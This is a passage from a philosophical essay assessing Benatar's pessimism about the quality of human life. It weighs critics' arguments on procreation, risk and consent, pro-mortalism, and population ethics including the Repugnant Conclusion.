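The length of life is a harder case for Landau, because people mind dying even though nobody can avoid it. In *Benatar and Metz on cosmic meaning and anti-natalism*, Lougheed uses death against Metz's claim that people shouldn't regret lacking a good they could never have had. Lougheed seems right about regret, but a life can be good even if people regret that it is short, just as a family can have a good holiday and still be sorry that it lasts only two weeks.

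Trisel thinks standards for a good life must be physically possible to meet, because otherwise the choice among them is arbitrary. One standard might require a painless life of at least 240 years in which every desire is fulfilled within 15 minutes. Another might require 50,000 years and fulfilment within one minute, and a third might require immortality and instant fulfilment. He sees no way to choose among these without considering what is possible. He also asks why, if context doesn't matter, we shouldn't compare humans with moles.

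Benatar says that choosing the highest standard is not arbitrary. He compares it to marking a student's work out of 100%, where the examiner can still set one threshold for a pass and another for a first-class mark. Trisel's standard also has an awkward consequence, since a life with slightly less agony than usual might count as good if the laws of nature made constant agony unavoidable.

So Benatar has the better argument about arbitrariness, but the marking analogy works against his pessimism. An essay marked 65% is far from perfect but still good. We can know that human lives fall far short of 100% without knowing whether they pass, and Benatar gives no independent reason to set the pass mark above what the best human lives achieve. His view that any imperfection makes starting a life a harm comes from the asymmetry argument, so the quality-of-life argument can't rely on it and remain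 separate.

### Weighing the good against the bad

Marsh's most general complaint is that Benatar describes the bad things in life at length and says little about the good ones. He compares this to arguing that the Earth is mostly brown and grey by listing deserts, rocks and tree trunks, without mentioning the oceans. Benatar might answer that people already notice the good things, so he has to stress the bad things they overlook. Marsh accepts that this can show that people overrate their lives, but thinks that showing all lives are bad requires considering the good things too.

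Benatar can avoid some of the adding up, because he thinks that certain horrors, such as severe burns, can stop a life from being good whatever else it contains. He also asks how many people escape all of severe pain, rape, assault, serious disease or disability, and early death. Probably few do. But these harms vary enormously, and someone who recovers from one serious illness hasn't obviously had a bad life. Landau notes that some people rebuild good lives even after terrible suffering, and that others never suffer like that. The horrors may justify calling some lives bad, but they can't show that every life is bad.

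In a review of Benatar's book, Harman (2009) says he does well to raise the worry that lives "may be worse than we think", but doesn't show that they are bad overall. (Marsh reports her as conceding that they are worse than we think, which is a little stronger than what she wrote.) Harman doubts that hunger, thirst and tiredness are always bad experiences. More importantly, she borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. On this view, loving relationships and rewarding work may be so valuable that ordinary discomforts hardly matter beside them, and even a life with cancer at a young age may be well worth living for its good experiences.

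Harman acknowledges that there might be higher-quality pains as well, which would be a difficulty for her view. She is inclined to think that there aren't any, but suggests one possible case, knowing that one's children are suffering horribly. That case seems strong, and grief for a child might be another. If there are such pains, the higher pleasures alone can't show that a life is good, because that depends on how much of each it contains. Many people have years of love and absorbing work and are spared the worst kinds of grief, so Harman's view is more plausible than Benatar's for them. It is much less secure for people who have little love or rewarding work, and she doesn't estimate how many of them there are.

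## What would follow for having children and for population ethics

The fact that a child's life would be very bad is an obvious reason not to create the child, but other reasons might outweigh it. Pallies (2024), in *Pessimism and Procreation*, assumes for the sake of argument that people are worse off for having been created, and argues that having children would often be permissible anyway. Parents can often know that their child will approve of having been created, and Pallies thinks this approval wouldn't be inappropriate even if the child is worse off.

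Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, retells one of his examples. A man thinks about waking his wife to show her the funny position in which their newborn is sleeping. She would be better off asleep, but he may wake her if he has good reason to think she will approve. The wife, however, knows how losing sleep affected her. If Benatar is right about self-assessments, people approve of having been born partly because they overlook how it harmed them. Their approval would carry much more weight if they still gave it after learning how bad their lives were.

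### Gambling with another person's life

Benatar has a fallback argument for readers who think that most lives are good. He compares having children to a game of Russian roulette in which the child is harmed if the parents lose. He says the gun is fully loaded if the asymmetry argument works, but that parents shouldn't fire it even if the argument fails and the gun is only partly loaded.

DeGrazia replies that many people have good lives, not just a few, so the odds are better than Benatar suggests. He also claims, without arguing for it, that would-be parents can often predict with reasonable confidence whether their child will have a good life. Trisel also thinks the odds are good, pointing out that 94% of children are born without a serious birth defect. Benatar answers that birth defects are only a few of the thousands of terrible things that can happen to someone, and that the risks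 add up over a lifetime. They do add up. If someone faced ten independent serious harms, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of suffering at least one would be 65%.

The bullet could stand for any serious harm or for a life so bad that nobody should have started it. Almost everyone suffers some serious harm, but far fewer people have lives that bad unless Benatar's pessimism is correct, and the fallback argument is supposed to work even if it isn't. He doesn't estimate how many such lives there would be if his pessimism were wrong.

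Smilansky objects that people willingly take considerable physical and emotional risks, so life's riskiness doesn't prove much. Benatar replies that people choose those risks for themselves, whereas parents impose the risks of existence on a child who has no say. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics makes the same distinction and adds that parents can recognize the risk without believing that all lives are bad.

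The lack of consent matters, but it can't settle the question. DeGrazia notes that we generally disapprove of harming people without their consent in order to benefit them, though not of harming them to prevent something worse. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save her life, but not to improve her looks. Having a child seems closer to the cosmetic operation, because a child who is never created doesn't need saving from anything. But a father who drives his small daughter to the beach exposes her to a slight risk of death for a pleasant afternoon, and few people would object. The drive is acceptable because the risk is tiny and the benefit likely. So the roulette argument also depends on how common very bad lives are and how bad they get.

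Some critics explain the duty not to create miserable people by saying that preventing harm takes priority over giving benefits. Benatar also argues that this principle would itself lead to antinatalism, given how much harm human lives contain. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg rejects the principle because people often risk harm to gain a benefit. Benatar replies that such trade-offs may be reasonable within a life but not when creating one.

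Whether antinatalism follows depends on how strongly we prioritize avoiding harm. Another critic, David Boonin, imagines a "Lucky Child" who will have a million units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain. If avoiding harm has absolute priority, it is wrong for her parents to create her. If each unit of pain counts ten times as much as a unit of pleasure, creating her is clearly permissible, and pain would have to count more than 10,000 times as much to change that. Real children will have far more pain relative to pleasure than she does. But unless the priority is absolute, we still need to know how much good and harm their lives will contain.

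### Marsh's dilemma for would-be parents

Marsh thinks that would-be parents may have a problem even if Benatar is wrong. Many lives may be too hard to assess, or they may be deeply mixed, much more so than people realise. He compares a mixed life to a film that someone would rate 5 or 5.5 out of 10 and recommend only with a warning about the price of admission. Marsh claims only that nobody has ruled out the possibility that many lives are like this.

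The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks procreation is usually permissible because parents can reasonably expect the good in their child's life to outweigh the bad significantly. They can't reasonably expect this if they can't tell how good lives are, or if the good and the bad nearly balance. The same difficulty affects DeGrazia's claim that parents can often predict whether their child's life will be good. A healthy couple with a steady income can predict that their child will probably do better than most. To conclude that the child will have a good life, they also need to know how good most lives are.

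Parents could adopt a lower standard. On what Marsh calls the zero line view, they may create anyone whose life is likely to be even barely worthwhile, which would permit many mixed lives. Marsh objects that it would also permit creating a child who will be a slave, as long as the slave's life is barely worthwhile. Parents could instead require only that the child will probably be satisfied with life. Most children would meet this standard, but not in every country, since average satisfaction in some is as low as 3.2 out of 10. Marsh also considers requiring more positive than negative feelings, and notes that 24% of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, don't report more positive than negative experiences on an average day.

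Marsh's best answer is the value of relationships. People rarely grieve so much that they wish they had never known the person who died, and he doubts that bias explains this. He finds this answer promising, but he doesn't think it is decisive because many good relationships go bad long before anyone dies.

The possibility that lives are too hard to assess counts against having children only if parents need positive evidence that their child's life will be good. It is reasonable to demand such evidence from a couple who know they might pass on a grave disease, but less reasonable to demand it from everyone if the only obstacle is that philosophers can't agree where the neutral level is. DeGrazia reaches a similar practical conclusion more simply. He believes many, perhaps most, decisions to have children are irresponsible because the parents lack the maturity, commitment or resources to be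 confident that their children will do well.

### Starting a life and continuing one

Benatar holds that lives not worth starting are often worth continuing, but DeGrazia doubts that Benatar can explain why. The most promising explanation DeGrazia can find is that people who already exist value their lives, which makes those lives better. But Benatar gives little weight to people's evaluations of their own lives, so he can't easily use this explanation.

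DeGrazia has another explanation for Benatar's example of the missing limb. People may think both that parents should avoid having a child without a limb and that the child's life would be well worth starting for the child's own sake. The first is a judgement about what the parents ought to do, and the second is about the child's interests. If so, the example doesn't show that starting a life requires a higher quality of life than continuing one.

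Benatar's own explanation relies on people's interest in continuing to exist. People can have this interest even if they overrate their lives, because it isn't a judgement about how good their lives are. That answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open how much suffering the interest can outweigh. Sušnik points out that if people can be wrong about whether their lives are good, they can also be wrong about whether those lives are worth continuing. He also asks why Benatar judges the quality of life from the point of view of the universe but uses a human standard for whether to continue it.

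In 2012, Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's view leads to "pro-mortalism", the view that death would be better than continued life for most people. Sullivan-Bissett defends a version of the argument in *Better to Return Whence We Came* (2022), as does Leak in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (2026). Both ask what would follow if Benatar's account of life were true, and neither argues that anyone ought to end their life.

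Benatar has several replies. Coming into existence can be a serious harm because of terrible things that happen late in life, even if the years before them are worth living. Death is also a serious harm because it deprives people of the good things ahead of them. A life can therefore be very bad without being bad enough to make death preferable. People's wish to go on living also matters, even if it isn't entirely rational. In *The Human Predicament* he adds that death annihilates the person, which is bad even when it deprives them of no future good.

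Sullivan-Bissett answers that Benatar hasn't refuted Epicurus, who held that death is not bad for the person who dies. Benatar replies that few people accept this view, and that it would imply that killing people doesn't harm them. But Sullivan-Bissett's argument doesn't depend on Epicurus's view, because if there is much more bad than good in people's lives, as Benatar says, death spares them more than it takes away.

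Leak accepts that death deprives and annihilates people, and still reaches the pro-mortalist conclusion. Benatar allows that optimism can improve a life enough to make it worth continuing. For instance, a cheerful outlook that adds 30 would raise the value of the rest of someone's life from -20 to +10. Leak replies that this helps only people whose lives are just short of being worth continuing, and that Benatar describes most lives as far worse than that.

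On annihilation, Leak discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's "Limbo Man", who would choose to spend part of his life in a coma just to put off its end, though he would gain no extra good experiences. Leak thinks this shows only a preference, and that a shorter life with slightly more good would be the better choice.

If Benatar's bleakest descriptions of life are right, these arguments succeed, and most lives are not worth continuing. That is a reason to reject the descriptions, since it is far more plausible that most people's lives are worth continuing than that nearly all lives are as bad as he says. Benatar reports that Sullivan-Bissett's co-author meant the 2012 paper's argument as a refutation of this kind, though Sullivan-Bissett did not. Benatar could consistently say instead that most lives are good enough to continue but not good enough to start. His case against procreation would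 then depend much more on the higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one.

Smilansky thinks the rarity of suicide is "a great embarrassment" for Benatar, because it suggests that life isn't so bad. Benatar replies that people who overrate their lives would want to go on living even if their lives were bad, and that evolution has given people a strong disposition to stay alive. Sullivan-Bissett agrees that Benatar has nothing to be embarrassed about. His reply answers the objection, but it shows only that the rarity of suicide is weak evidence about whether lives are good or bad.

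Smilansky also suggests that creating people is a reasonable risk because someone whose life becomes terrible can nearly always end it. Benatar calls this callous, since facing such a choice is appalling and the death would leave family and friends bereaved. This is a good answer, because a way out that does so much harm doesn't make the risk acceptable.

### Adding people to a population

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, where lives below the neutral level count as negative. Adding a person therefore makes things better if their life is above that level and worse if it is below, provided nobody else is affected.

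The size of the bias therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a country gains 1,000 people who rate their lives at +3, like those in the middling country in the earlier example. If they overrate their lives by 2 points, each is really at +1, and together they add 1,000 units of well-being. If they overrate them by 3, they add nothing. If they overrate them by 4, each is at -1, and together they subtract 1,000. The psychological research doesn't measure the error nearly precisely enough to determine which case is real.

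Even if all lives are below neutral, the total view doesn't support Benatar's claim that having children is always wrong. A child whose well-being is -1 but who raises that of each of two parents by 2 increases the total by 3. Benatar would object that the parents are using the child for their own benefit, but the total view has no rule against that.

The total view also leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of +1 each have a total of 10 billion, which is more than the 8 billion total of a billion people at +8. Most philosophers find it hard to believe that the larger population is better.

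The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the conclusion, partly because he thinks ordinary lives, even comfortable ones, may be only just worth living. If he is right, the larger population would live roughly as we do, which is much less repugnant than a world of people barely getting by. A moderate optimism bias would support his view, since people whose lives are really at +1 would report +3 if they overrated them by 2. But if they overrate their lives by 4, people who report +3 are really at -1. Ten billion such people would have a total of -10 billion, and the total view implies it would be better if they had never existed. Tännsjö and Benatar could therefore reach opposite conclusions about creating ordinary lives while disagreeing by only a couple of points about how good those lives are.

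Benatar's pessimism doesn't refute Parfit's reasoning, because Parfit assumes that the lives in the larger population are worth living. If Benatar is right, it follows only that those lives are better than any actual human life.

The total view gives us a reason to create happy people for the sake of the well-being they would have. This conflicts with the common belief that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. If all lives are very bad, that common belief implies antinatalism even without Benatar's asymmetry argument, because the duty not to create miserable people covers every possible child.

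Gerald Harrison, another antinatalist, argues that the common belief supports antinatalism even if many lives are good. In his view, a duty exists only if breaking it would wrong someone. Parents who create a child wrong that child by breaking a duty not to cause suffering. Not creating a happy child wrongs nobody, so parents have no duty to create one, and no such duty can outweigh the duty not to cause suffering.

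This goes too far, because a person's pleasures could make up for their pains without being a reason to create that person. McMahan's standard seems to work this way, since it lets the good in a child's life outweigh the bad but doesn't require anyone to have children. On this view, whether parents may have a child still depends on how good the child's life will be.

Sauchelli rejects Benatar's asymmetry because of cases like the blissful life with a single pinprick, but argues that there are "supreme evils", and that enough of them make human existence bad overall, however much good it also contains. Sauchelli concludes that humanity has a shared duty to stop procreating and to develop morally acceptable ways to do so, provided that stopping doesn't cause more such evils. Lan (2025) similarly argues in *Global Horrendous Evil* that procreation as a collective endeavour will inevitably perpetuate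 life-ruining evils, even if civilisation makes good progress.

This argument doesn't require self-assessments to be wrong. Nearly everyone could have a good life and know it, and the supreme evils in the remaining lives could still make human existence bad overall. It is also a reply to Pallies, because if no amount of good can outweigh these evils, neither can people's approval of having been born. But accepting it means believing that no number of good lives could make up for a limited number of terrible ones. Sauchelli's proviso is also hard to meet, since the last generation would grow old with no younger people to care for them.
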